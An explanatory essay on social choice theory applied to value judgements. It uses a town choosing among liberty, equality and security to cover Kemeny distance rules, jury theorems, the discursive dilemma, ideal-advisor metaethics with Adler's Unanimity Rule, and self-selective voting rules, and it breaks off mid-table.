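Teddy Seidenfeld doubts that strong Pareto suits even preferences. He argues that if the town prefers liberty, it should be willing to give something up for it, but it is hard to see why it should when ninety people in a hundred do not care. Rabinowicz replies that the town should give up only a little, in proportion to the small number of people who would benefit.

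Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out that the group's task also matters. Suppose the charter must name just one leading value. All 100 citizens agree that liberty is among the best candidates, but only 90 would say so of equality. The town should then name liberty, even though it should not declare liberty more important than equality. Rabinowicz accepts this.

The argument also depends on what a tie on a ballot means. A citizen who ties liberty and equality disagrees with the ten if she has thought about the two values and finds them equally important, but not if she has no opinion. If most of the ninety tied them because they had never considered the question, the town would have much less reason to side with the ninety.

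### Choosing the ranking closest to everyone's

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a way around Arrow's theorem. He suggested that a group measure how far apart rankings are and adopt the one with the smallest average distance from its members' rankings, instead of testing rules against a list of conditions.

With only two options, every such method violates the strong Pareto condition, whatever measure it uses. In Rabinowicz's proof, *m* of *n* people rank liberty above equality, and the rest rank the two as equal. Let *k* be the distance between those two rankings.

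- If the group ranks liberty higher, it is at distance 0 from *m* people and *k* from the other *n − m*, so the average distance is (*n − m*)*k*/*n*.
- If the group ranks the two level, it is at distance *k* from *m* people and 0 from the rest, so the average distance is *mk*/*n*.

The tie is closer whenever most people judge the two values equal (*m* < *n − m*). In the town of 100, the average distance is 0.9*k* for ranking liberty higher and 0.1*k* for the tie.

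With three or more options, the choice of measure matters. Kemeny's measure compares rankings one pair of options at a time. It adds 2 if the rankings put the pair in opposite orders, and 1 if one ranking ties the pair and the other does not. The *Kemeny rule* selects whichever ranking has the smallest average distance on this measure. In 1978, W. D. Cook and L. M. Seiford proposed a different measure, which numbers the places in each ranking from the top, gives tied options the average of the places they share, and adds up how far each option moves between the two rankings.

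The two measures disagree about the majority cycle, in which Ana's ranking is LES, Ben's is ESL and Carla's is SLE.

| Measure | Town's ranking | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | LES | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8/3 |
| Kemeny | Three-way tie | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cook–Seiford | LES | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8/3 |
| Cook–Seiford | Three-way tie | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

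By symmetry, ESL and SLE have the same averages as LES. The Kemeny rule therefore excludes the tie and allows any of the citizens' own rankings. But the tie is closest on the Cook–Seiford measure, because each value has an average place of 2 and every citizen ranks each value within one place of that.

This stems from a disagreement about when one ranking is a compromise between two others. Kemeny holds that a compromise may not include a claim that both sides reject. Ana and Carla both deny that equality is at least as good as liberty, so the three-way tie, which implies that it is, does not count as a compromise. Cook and Seiford require only that each value's place in the compromise lie between its places in the two rankings, and the tie meets that test.

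Rabinowicz finds the tie the more natural compromise. As a compromise between preferences, it is appealing because nobody's first choice comes last. It is less attractive as a judgement, because it would mean that liberty, equality and security are equally important, and none of the three citizens believes this about any pair. Yet people often average differing estimates, and nobody objects when the average matches no one's estimate. Which measure is better depends on whether a citizen's ranking is more like a set of separate claims or a rough measurement of importance.

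The Kemeny rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence. Suppose Carla moves liberty above security, changing her ranking from SLE to LSE. The rule now selects only LES, which puts liberty above equality. Before the change, it also allowed ESL, which puts equality above liberty, even though no citizen has changed how they rank those two values.

The Kemeny rule does not violate strong Pareto in every case where a majority ranks two values equally. Suppose Ana still holds LES, Ben puts equality first and ties the other two, and Carla ties liberty and security above equality. A majority ranks liberty and security equally, but majorities also put liberty above equality and equality above security, and the town cannot respect all three opinions. The Kemeny rule selects LES, which has an average distance of 2, compared with 7/3 for every ranking that ties liberty with security. Rabinowicz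 regards such cases as marginal, because the rule rejects the majority's tie only when other options come between the two values.

### Majorities as evidence

A group judgement that is close to people's opinions is worth little if those opinions are wrong. Condorcet gave the classic argument that a majority is likely to be right. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent. *Condorcet's jury theorem* states that the probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

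Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). The total is 0.648, which is higher than any one voter's chance. With 11 voters the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters about 98%.

Jury theorems apply to the charter only if the voters' value judgements can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls reliance on facts about correctness their central philosophical commitment. These facts must also be independent of the vote. If "liberty matters more than equality" were true merely because most citizens voted for it, the majority would always be right, but the vote would not be evidence of any separate fact.

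Voters must also do better than chance, which is harder to check for values than for other matters. A hospital can check its doctors' diagnoses against later test results, but no such test exists for whether liberty matters more than equality. If a shared prejudice makes each voter right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and the majority among 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. National parliaments with hundreds of members have reached opposite decisions on euthanasia. This is some evidence that large groups are not almost certain to find the moral truth, though some of the disagreement may be about the likely effects of a law and not about values.

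The requirement of independence fails more often than people expect. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but according to the encyclopedia, their votes still have common causes, such as shared evidence and a shared language. For values, a shared upbringing is another common cause. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the town's traditions are a good guide to liberty and equality. Each citizen has a 70% chance of judging correctly if the traditions are a good guide, and a 20% chance if they are misleading. Each citizen is then right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But however many citizens vote, the majority's chance of being right never rises above 80%, because if the traditions are misleading, a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely.

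Considering good and misleading traditions separately restores independence, but then the citizens are better than chance only when the tradition is good. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, but defends the more modest view that larger groups tend to be more reliable. The example fits that view, since a larger vote raises the town's chance of being right from 60% towards 80%.

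Condorcet meant his argument to cover whole rankings of values as well as single questions. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right about every pair of options, and that a voter's errors about different pairs are independent. Three citizens comparing three pairs of values make nine judgements. LES, ESL and SLE each agree with five of them, and the other three orders each agree with four. If each judgement has a 60% chance of being right and all six orders were equally likely before the vote, LES, ESL and SLE now have a probability of 20% each, and the others about 13% each. The vote is therefore only weak evidence about which order is right.

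The Kemeny rule selects the same three orders because, as the economist Peyton Young showed in 1988, on Condorcet's assumptions it always selects the rankings most likely to be true. Rabinowicz thinks that a group might also care how far its ranking is likely to be from the truth. If the true order contains no ties, a three-way tie is certainly false, but it is never more than 3 away from the true order on Kemeny's measure, whereas a wrong strict order can be 6 away. He leaves open how well distance-based methods would serve this aim.

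### The discursive dilemma

So far each citizen has submitted only a ranking. In a real debate citizens also give reasons, and a group may want its official reasons to support its decisions. Suppose the town agrees to give privacy its own article in the charter if and only if privacy matters for its own sake and the article on liberty does not already protect it.

| Citizen | Privacy matters for its own sake | Liberty article leaves it unprotected | Privacy should have its own article |
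|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each citizen's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most citizens accept each premise and the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion, yet most reject the conclusion. This inconsistency is called the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) illustrate it with a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

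In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), they had proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgements are *complete* (she accepts either a proposition or its negation), *consistent*, and *deductively closed* (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). No rule always gives the group judgements with these properties while meeting three conditions:

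- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- *Anonymity*: the rule gives all members equal weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The table is enough to prove this for three people. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and the number required must be the same for every proposition. Each premise has two supporters, and so does the denial that both are true, which Ben and Carla accept. If two supporters are enough, the town accepts both premises and also denies that both are true, which is inconsistent. If two are not enough, the town does not accept the denial, so by completeness it must accept that both premises are true. It must then accept each premise with only two supporters,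 which contradicts the assumption that two are not enough.

The majority cycle has the same structure. "Liberty ranks above equality" and "equality ranks above security" are the premises, transitivity connects them, and "liberty ranks above security" is the conclusion that the majority rejects. List and Pettit use this parallel to derive a theorem about strict rankings that resembles Arrow's. Their conditions are in some ways more demanding than his, since they require the group to give everyone equal weight, where he only forbids a dictator, and to treat all pairs of options alike. But they don't need the Pareto condition, so a town that rejected it for value judgements would still face an impossibility result.

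### Deciding by premises or by conclusions

Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, because it requires the group to judge a conclusion as if it had no connection with the reasons for it. Without this condition, the town could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Privacy would then get its own article and the town would have a consistent explanation of its decision, but the vote would overrule two citizens out of three. If the town voted only on the conclusion, the charter would match what most citizens think it should contain, with no separate article on privacy, but the town would have no consistent explanation of its decision.

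If the premises have true answers, the jury theorem helps to compare the two methods. Suppose that both premises are true, and that each citizen has an independent 60% chance of judging each one correctly. A majority of three citizens then has a 64.8% chance of being right about each premise, and about a 42% chance of being right about both. A single citizen reaches the right conclusion only by being right about both premises, which has a 36% chance, so a majority of three voting on the conclusion is right only about 30% of the time. With 101 citizens, voting on the premises gives the right result about 96% of the time, while voting on the conclusion almost never does.

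In a small group, though, voting on the conclusion can be more reliable than voting on the premises. If both premises are false, three citizens reach the right conclusion about 93% of the time by voting on the conclusion and 88% by voting on the premises. Even so, the case for voting on premises is strong when a large group is competent to judge each of them, because people who are fairly reliable about each step of an argument may be unreliable about its conclusion.

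Voting on premises has drawbacks of its own. The result depends on which propositions the town treats as premises, so whoever lists them has some power over the charter. Voting this way also gives Ben a motive to misreport his values. He believes that privacy matters for its own sake, but by denying this he can keep the new article out of the charter.

### When reasons defeat a unanimous verdict

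In the privacy case, at least one citizen agreed with the conclusion reached by voting on the premises. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes a case in which nobody does. Three judges must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, behaved negligently, and thereby caused harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose damages. Yet every premise has a two-to-one majority, so a panel that votes on the premises must award damages against the unanimous opinion of its members.

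The panel can prevent this by requiring more than two-thirds support for each premise. If all three premises pass, fewer than one-third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge must accept all three. But this remedy works only for simple connections between premises and conclusions. Suppose the town recognises something as a fundamental value if it passes at least two of four tests. Ana, Ben and Carla all think privacy passes the first test. Ana thinks it also passes the second, Ben the third and Carla the fourth. Each concludes that privacy qualifies, but only the first test has majority support, so the town must conclude that privacy does not.

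Changing the voting threshold would only make the problem arise for a different combination of members' judgements. Suppose a decision depends on at least four criteria and requires more than one of them, but not all, to be met. Nehring proved that any rule that settles each criterion separately will then contradict a unanimous verdict for some combination of judgements, unless the rule makes one member a dictator.

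A group can avoid the conflict by settling all the criteria at once. For example, it could choose the consistent set of judgements whose least popular judgement has the most support. This method never overrides a unanimous verdict, but it can change the group's reasons in strange ways. In Nehring's example, two of seven judges change their minds about whether a defendant had a duty of care, and the panel's finding on negligence switches from yes to no, although no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

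Nehring argues that whether a unanimous verdict should prevail depends on whose interests are at stake. He imagines two partners considering an investment that will repay ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each partner therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and would decline. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% and 50%, which implies a 25% chance of success and clearly favours investing.

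If the partners are investing their own money, overriding them both seems paternalistic. They have already heard each other's opinions, and people are generally entitled to make mistakes with their own money. But if they are trustees investing for a child, their wishes carry no weight in themselves, and their opinions matter only as evidence about the two events. If the evidence about each event is separate, their estimates for those events already include all of it, and their shared conclusion adds no further evidence. Nehring thinks the trustees may therefore be right to invest.

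Nehring admits that this is close to a paradox, because either trustee acting alone, with the same information, would be right to decline. The example also depends on how the trustees combine their estimates. If they used the geometric mean (the square root of the product), they would give each event a probability of 30% and the investment a 9% chance of success, and there would be no conflict. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that unanimity must always prevail than to trust any particular way of overriding it.

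A charter has something in common with both cases. The citizens who vote on it will live under it, and as far as it concerns only them, they can claim the right to make their own mistakes. But it will also bind their children and people who move to the town later, and the citizens are more like trustees for those people.

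## Moral facts as the verdict of an idealised community

If the citizens can be right or wrong about liberty and equality, something must make one answer correct. According to *ideal-advisor theories*, the correct answer is the one people would prefer if they were informed, rational and impartial. Moral facts therefore depend on people's attitudes, but a real vote cannot settle what matters, because real voters may be ignorant or biased. The philosopher Kawall stresses that an ideal observer's approval makes actions right, and that the observer does not simply recognise actions that are already right.

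### One advisor or many

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person.

Peter Railton gave separate accounts of a person's own good and of morality. What is good for Ana is what a fully informed Ana would want her actual self to want. An action is morally wrong if people in general, fully informed and weighing everyone's well-being impartially, would disapprove of allowing it in their basic scheme of cooperation.

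Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues that people have a reason to do something in certain circumstances only if all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances. On this view, moral reasons are the ones with a distinctive subject matter, such as other people's important interests.

Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts it with the relevant information. On his account, an action is wrong if it would violate any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for their society. In case fully rational people would support different codes, Brandt offers an alternative, on which "wrong" refers to the code that the speaker would support if she were fully rational.

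These theories appeal partly because they explain how people can be mistaken about morality and still be moved by it. Ana can be wrong about what ideal advisors would want. But if she believes that someone like her, thinking calmly and with good information, would want her to keep a promise, that belief will tend to motivate her. The theories also need no facts beyond psychological ones.

Brandt's alternative points to a difficulty for theories with several advisors. If a theory has only one advisor, her ranking is the moral ranking. If it has several, its defenders must either show that the advisors cannot disagree or say what the moral facts are when they do. The second option requires a rule for aggregating the advisors' rankings, and Adler found that metaethicists had barely discussed which rule to use.

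### Adler's conditions

Adler adapts Arrow's framework. The advisors' idealised preferences replace the ballots, and the result is a set of moral facts about which options are better. Rankings must be transitive, but both the advisors' rankings and the moral ranking may be incomplete. A rule must meet three conditions familiar from the earlier theorems, now applied to what is morally better: weak Pareto, independence and anonymity. It must also meet two new ones:

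- *Intermediate Pareto*: if every advisor ranks one option at least as high as another, it is morally at least as good.
- *Consistency across situations*: if the advisors rank two sets of options in the same pattern, the moral rankings of the two sets also have the same pattern.

Most of these conditions follow from the idea that the advisors' preferences constitute the moral facts. The advisors cannot be unanimously mistaken, so the Pareto conditions hold. No advisor is an expert on independent moral facts, so none deserves extra weight. Consistency across situations ensures that the nature of the options affects the result only through the advisors' preferences.

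The rule must also cover every profile that ideal advisors could have. Adler imagines three options that differ only in whether they involve torturing no babies, 10 babies or 100,000. It is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would prefer more torture. But if one option causes physical injury, another a substantial loss of liberty, and the third pain and suffering, it is easier to believe that every ranking is possible. The choice between liberty, equality and security looks more like the second case.

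### Why only the Unanimity Rule survives

Under the *Unanimity Rule*, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor ranks it at least as high. Adler proves that with an unrestricted domain and more than two options, no other rule satisfies weak Pareto, intermediate Pareto, anonymity and independence.

To see why, suppose there are three advisors, Ana, Ben and Carla, and some rule makes liberty at least as good as equality although Ben ranks equality above liberty. By independence, this result must stay the same if the advisors change only how they rank security. Now suppose Ben ranks security between equality and liberty, while Ana and Carla rank it last.

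1. Liberty is still at least as good as equality.
2. Equality is better than security, because all three advisors rank it higher.
3. By transitivity, liberty is better than security.

Ana and Carla have now prevailed over Ben on liberty and security. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, being decisive over one pair of values makes them decisive over every pair. By anonymity, so are any other two advisors. But then the profile LES, ESL, SLE produces a cycle, which transitivity forbids. The rule is therefore impossible, and Ben's opposition alone is enough to stop liberty from being at least as good as equality.

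An advisor who cannot compare two options can block a ranking just as an opponent can. Suppose Ben and Carla rank liberty above equality, Ana cannot compare them, and a rule makes liberty at least as good as equality. Adler shows that if all the advisors view equality and security just as they view liberty and equality, the rule must also make equality at least as good as security. Now suppose Ben and Carla hold LES, while Ana ranks security above liberty but cannot compare equality with either. The rule then makes liberty at least as good as equality, and equality at least as good as security, so it must make liberty at least as good as security. But Ana ranks security above liberty, and by the previous argument, one such opponent is enough to block this result.

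So an option is at least as good as another only if every advisor ranks it at least as high. Intermediate Pareto adds the converse, that an option is at least as good as another if every advisor ranks it at least as high. Together these two claims are the Unanimity Rule.

Other rules are possible when the advisors' rankings can vary less. For instance, majority voting meets the four conditions if the number of advisors is odd and their rankings are always complete and single-peaked. Consistency across situations removes this exception, because it requires the same pattern of preferences to have the same result in every case. Suppose ideal advisors could rank three tax policies only in single-peaked ways, but could rank three other options in any way. The Unanimity Rule must govern the other options, so it must govern the tax policies as well.

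### How much is left unranked

If Ana, Ben and Carla are the ideal advisors and keep their original rankings, liberty, equality and security are incomparable. There is no moral fact about which matters more, and the three are not equally important either, since that would require every advisor to rank them equally.

The rule also leaves a lot unranked in less extreme cases. This table counts the 216 possible profiles of strict rankings for three advisors.

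| Pairs of values ranked | Number of profiles |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 |
| Two | 36 |
| One | 72 |
| None | 102 |

If Ana and Ben hold LES and Carla holds LSE, for example, liberty comes first but equality and security are incomparable. Agreement is harder with more advisors. If each advisor ranked the values at random, three would agree about a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten would agree once in 512 times. Ideal advisors would not choose at random, so these figures are a poor guide to how often they would agree. But on the version Adler finds appealing, the advisors include every existing person, and one dissenter among billions would make two values incomparable.

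The rule also satisfies strong Pareto, which Rabinowicz rejected for value judgements because it lets a few people who see a difference between two options prevail over many who see none. Adler did not assume strong Pareto, but it follows from his conditions. He admits that some readers may prefer to call the options incomparable in such a case. Those readers can replace intermediate Pareto with the weaker requirement that two options are equally good if every advisor ranks them equally. This allows some other rules, but under all of them two options are incomparable if any two advisors rank them in opposite orders.

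### Whether ideal advisors would agree

If ideal advisors always had the same complete ranking, none of this would matter, because the moral ranking would be theirs. In the 1990s Smith argued that fully rational agents would converge. He claimed that when we call a desire justified, we partly mean that other people could also see the justification.

Adler reconstructs the argument by supposing that the advisors know all the same facts, including one another's preferences. If Ana puts liberty first and Ben puts equality first, Ana must admit that someone equally informed who reasons just as well does not share her preference. So she cannot claim that her preference has a justification Ben could also see.

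This works only if a justification is not allowed to refer to the person who gives it. One person might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she grew up with, and another might prefer modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can understand the other's justification without changing her mind. Impartiality does not remove the problem. In Adler's example, Sarah sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held. Adler concludes that one can reasonably believe or deny that rationality forces convergence.

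Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, is more pessimistic. He sees no reason why better information and more coherent desires would lead someone who wants others to flourish for its own sake to agree with someone who wants them to suffer for its own sake. Deliberation could even increase disagreement. Two people who differ slightly over income tax might find that one's desires fit best into a radically egalitarian outlook and the other's into a laissez-faire one. A single person's desires might also fit two systems equally well. In that case there may be no fact about what her ideal self would want, which is a problem even for theories with only one advisor.

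Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that the agreement would also have to extend well beyond morality. Smith can allow for differences of taste by treating them as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if she preferred wine, she would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. But some people want to dress fashionably in the future even if they stop caring about fashion by then. They treat fashion as an ideal rather than a taste, and fully rational agents would have to agree about such ideals too.

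Smith went further and claimed that without convergence nobody would have any reasons for action. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, since it would mean that disagreement among rational agents could leave a person with no reason to avoid pain. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply to another objection, the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, is inadequate because Smith's account requires unanimity.

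Adler argues that moral facts can exist without full convergence among advisors. Under the Unanimity Rule, advisors create moral facts wherever they all agree. If they all rank liberty above equality, that ranking is a moral fact, even if they disagree about where security ranks.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his original case for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and reject them. One ends up a coherent utilitarian and the other a coherent contractualist. To tell which of them is the ideal reasoner, we must know whose premises are credible. The obvious test is whether the premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, but the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to determine that truth.

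Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, and its ability to do so is more secure if all agents have two desires. One is that everyone be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and the other is not to interfere when others do so. He concludes that all ideal agents share these two desires but may differ in the rest. He concedes that the argument leaves the weight of each desire vague, and suggests that people could agree on social rules to make it more definite. Even if he is right, the town would learn that helping people and leaving them alone both matter, but not whether liberty, equality or security comes first.

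### Going beyond pairwise rankings

Someone who thinks the Unanimity Rule leaves too much unranked could drop independence. Adler thinks ordinary moral talk supports the condition. If a government is comparing a policy that promotes happiness with one that promotes liberty, it would be odd if the better of the two depended on whether a health policy was also under consideration. Yet he allows that a theorist might give up independence on seeing how much incomparability it produces. In a parallel problem about well-being, Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend rules that violate it. (*Extended preferences* compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another.)

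The Borda count is one such rule, but its results can depend on how finely the options are divided. This is stranger here than in an election, because if the Borda count determined the moral facts, listing privacy separately from liberty could change whether liberty really mattered more than equality.

A theorist could instead drop the restriction to rankings and use numbers that measure how strongly each advisor prefers one option to another, but Adler doubts that moral preferences have any strength for such numbers to measure. He accepts that well-being comes in comparable amounts, so it makes sense to say that curing Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would. But Adler thinks it would be weird to tell Ron to give to Oxfam and not Greenpeace because preventing hunger would bring him more "moral satisfaction".

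That conclusion may be too strong, because people do say that one wrong is much worse than another. An advisor might likewise think that liberty matters far more than equality but only slightly more than security. Even so, different advisors' scores would still have no common scale, and their shared knowledge of the facts would not provide one.

### Making moral facts and tracking them

*Moral realism*, in the sense that contrasts with ideal-advisor theories, holds that moral facts do not depend on what anyone prefers or would prefer. On this view, ideal advisors may track these facts well, but they do not determine them. Adler notes that if goodness were a natural property with its own role in explaining events, a whole community could be wrong about it, just as everyone could be wrong about the laws of physics.

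Under realism, the Pareto conditions therefore lose their special authority. If every advisor ranks liberty above equality, that may be strong evidence that liberty matters more, but their agreement does not make it true. Anonymity loses its basis too, because some advisors may be better judges than others. The jury theorem fits realism, since it treats each vote as evidence of a fact that is independent of the votes.

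A realist doesn't need ideal reasoners to converge, because there can be a truth that some of them miss. Smith accepts that this position is available but thinks it gives up an important role that moral facts should have, which is to make it possible for everyone to get along by freely doing what they have reason to do. On his view, facts hidden even from ideal reasoners could not make this possible.

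On a realist view, the town can only discover which values matter most. It still has to choose what to put in its charter, but it may choose wrongly, even if everyone agrees. It has a free choice only where values are in fact equal or incomparable.

Ideal-advisor theories also make values something to discover, because voting cannot change what the citizens would want if they were better informed and impartial. But the citizens would be discovering a fact about people, so if the advisors are only the idealised members of one town, the town's moral facts can change when someone moves in. Under the Unanimity Rule, a newcomer can make two values incomparable or break a tie between them, but can never make incomparable values comparable. Where ideal advisors disagree, there is nothing further to discover. If Ana, Ben and Carla would keep their present rankings after ideal reflection, the town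 could adopt LES, ESL or SLE without putting a less important value above a more important one.

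## Choosing the rule by which values will be chosen

Even if Ana, Ben and Carla could adopt LES, ESL or SLE without error, they would still need a rule for choosing one. Different rules can produce different charters from the same ballots, so whoever chooses the rule may in effect choose the leading value. If the citizens vote on the rule, they need a rule for that vote, and another rule for choosing that one. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) called this "a problem of infinite regression" in *The Calculus of Consent*.

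They proposed to stop the regress by requiring unanimity at the constitutional level. If everyone accepts a rule, the group doesn't have to justify imposing it on a dissenting minority. They argued that people can agree on rules even when their interests differ, because each person may expect a rule to benefit her overall even if it sometimes works against her. This is plausible for a rule that will govern hundreds of ordinary decisions, but less so for a single vote on fundamental values among people who know one another's rankings. Ana, for example, has little reason to accept a rule that she can see will put security first.

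### Applying a rule to itself

Another proposal is to look for a rule that would select itself. If a town used the Borda count to choose among voting rules and some other rule won, the Borda count would fail by its own standard. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, regard a rule that fails in this way as inconsistent.

The economist Semih Koray made the idea precise in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000). He considered rules that always pick exactly one winner and assumed that people rank rules only by their results. A citizen who ranks liberty above equality therefore prefers a rule that would choose liberty to one that would choose equality. If two rules would choose the same value, she is indifferent between them, and the tie may be broken either way.

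A rule is *self-selective* for a given profile and list of rival rules if it chooses itself over those rivals under at least one way of breaking these ties. It is *universally self-selective* if it does so for every profile and every finite list of neutral rivals. The rule must also be neutral, so that it can choose among rules the same way it chooses among values.

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, give an example with five voters and four options, which here become values.

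| Citizens | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Liberty | Equality | Security | Prosperity |
| Two | Equality | Security | Prosperity | Liberty |

Under *plurality*, the option with the most first places wins, so liberty wins with three. The Borda count, with four points for first place, gives equality 17 points, liberty 14, security 12 and prosperity 7. If the citizens then vote on which of the two rules to use, three prefer plurality, because it chooses liberty, and two prefer the Borda count. With only two options, the Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so it selects plurality over itself by 8 points to 7.

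Plurality can fail in the same way. Suppose two of five citizens put liberty first, while the other three each put a different value first and rank liberty last. Liberty wins under plurality. If everyone who does not put equality first puts it second, equality wins under the Borda count. The three who rank liberty last then prefer the Borda count, so a plurality vote between the two rules selects the Borda count.

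### Why only a dictatorship always selects itself

Koray's theorem concerns neutral rules that are also *unanimous*, meaning that they choose any option that everyone ranks first. With three or more options, such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. If Ana is the dictator, the rule always chooses her favourite value. She cannot prefer the result of any other rule, so she can always choose her own dictatorship. A rule that always chose Ana's least favourite option would also select itself, but it would not be unanimous.

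To see why other rules fail, suppose a rule chooses liberty from the town's three values, and a rival rule chooses security. Each citizen then ranks the two rules as she ranks liberty and security. The rule can select itself only if it also chooses liberty when liberty and security are the only options. So the winning value must beat every other value one-on-one, and removing losing values must not change the result.

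This is a form of independence, adapted to rules that pick a winner. Koray proved that a neutral, unanimous rule is universally self-selective exactly when it satisfies this condition and a Pareto condition. That is why his theorem is so close to Arrow's, although Koray derived independence from the requirement that a rule select itself instead of assuming it as Arrow did.

The majority cycle shows how a dictator emerges. Ana ranks the values LES, with liberty first and security last, while Ben ranks them ESL and Carla SLE. If a self-selective rule chooses liberty, it must also choose liberty over security, although only Ana prefers liberty to security. Neutrality treats all pairs of values alike, so Ana prevails over the other two on every pair.

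Ana also prevails when either Ben or Carla agrees with her. Suppose, to the contrary, that Carla could get security chosen over liberty when Ana and Ben both prefer liberty. Let Ana rank the values LES, Ben ELS and Carla ESL.

1. Liberty beats equality, because Ana prevails when the other two oppose her.
2. Equality beats security, because everyone ranks it higher.
3. Security beats liberty, by assumption.

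Each value loses to another, so the rule cannot choose one that beats both others. The assumption must be false, and the same argument applies to Ben. Ana is therefore a dictator. Ben would have been the dictator if the rule had chosen equality in the original cycle, and Carla would have been if it had chosen security.

### Contests between two rules

Koray's test allows any number of rival rules, but real electorates usually compare an existing rule with a single alternative. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman cite three referendums, in which Swiss voters adopted proportional representation in 1918, New Zealanders replaced first-past-the-post in 1993, and British voters kept first-past-the-post in 2011.

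They therefore asked whether more rules would select themselves if they were compared with only one rival at a time. They proved that a neutral rule passes this test if and only if it passes Koray's. The argument about Ana helps explain why, because it uses only one rival at a time.

Majority rule does better if the profiles are restricted to those with a *strong Condorcet winner*, an option that more than half of the voters prefer to each of the others. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that, under this restriction, majority rule is the only self-selective rule that is unanimous, neutral and gives all voters equal weight. If a rival rule would produce a different result, more than half of the voters prefer the result of majority rule, so they vote for majority rule.

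Majority rule would have chosen liberty in the first five-citizen example and equality in the second, and it would have selected itself both times. This is a good argument for majority rule when it yields a clear winner. But Ana, Ben and Carla's original rankings form a cycle, so the result does not help them.

### Limiting the list of rivals

Koray and Slinko think the original test is too demanding, because a rule must defeat even rivals that no society would consider. They examined a constitution that admits only rules that always choose a Pareto-optimal option. If the list of rivals is varied enough, the only rules that pass are dictatorships and rules that always choose a particular person's least favourite Pareto-optimal option. Koray and Slinko note that the second kind gives nobody an unfair advantage, but it is hard to see why a town would want to choose its charter this way.

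A shorter list can create the opposite problem, in which several rules each select themselves. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters, again restated here in terms of values.

| Citizens | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Liberty, security, equality, prosperity |
| 4 | Equality, liberty, security, prosperity |
| 5 | Security, liberty, equality, prosperity |
| 6 | Prosperity, equality, liberty, security |

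The Borda count chooses liberty, majority rule chooses equality, plurality chooses prosperity, and a run-off between the two values with the most first places chooses security. Each citizen ranks these four rules in the same order as the values they choose, so every rule selects itself. Self-selectivity therefore gives the town no reason to prefer any of them over the others.

*Selection closedness* relaxes the test in another way, requiring only that a family of rules always select one of its own members. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) reports that only dictatorships and their opposites pass even this test, unless the family includes every neutral rule. A weaker version admits many points-based methods, such as the Borda count.

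### Constitutions that would survive a vote

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask only that a rule survive attempts to replace it. In their model, a group will vote on whether to change the status quo, and a rule is a threshold, the number of votes needed for change. Members do not yet know how they will vote, but each has some probability of favouring change. Those more likely to favour it tend to want a lower threshold. A rule is *self-stable* if, in a vote held under that rule, no other threshold would get enough support to replace it.

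Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five members want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. Each member likes a threshold less the further it moves from their favourite in either direction.

| Votes now needed | Members who would change the rule | Their preferred change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Raise it |
| 2 | Two | Raise it to 3 |
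| 3 | Three | Lower it to 2 |
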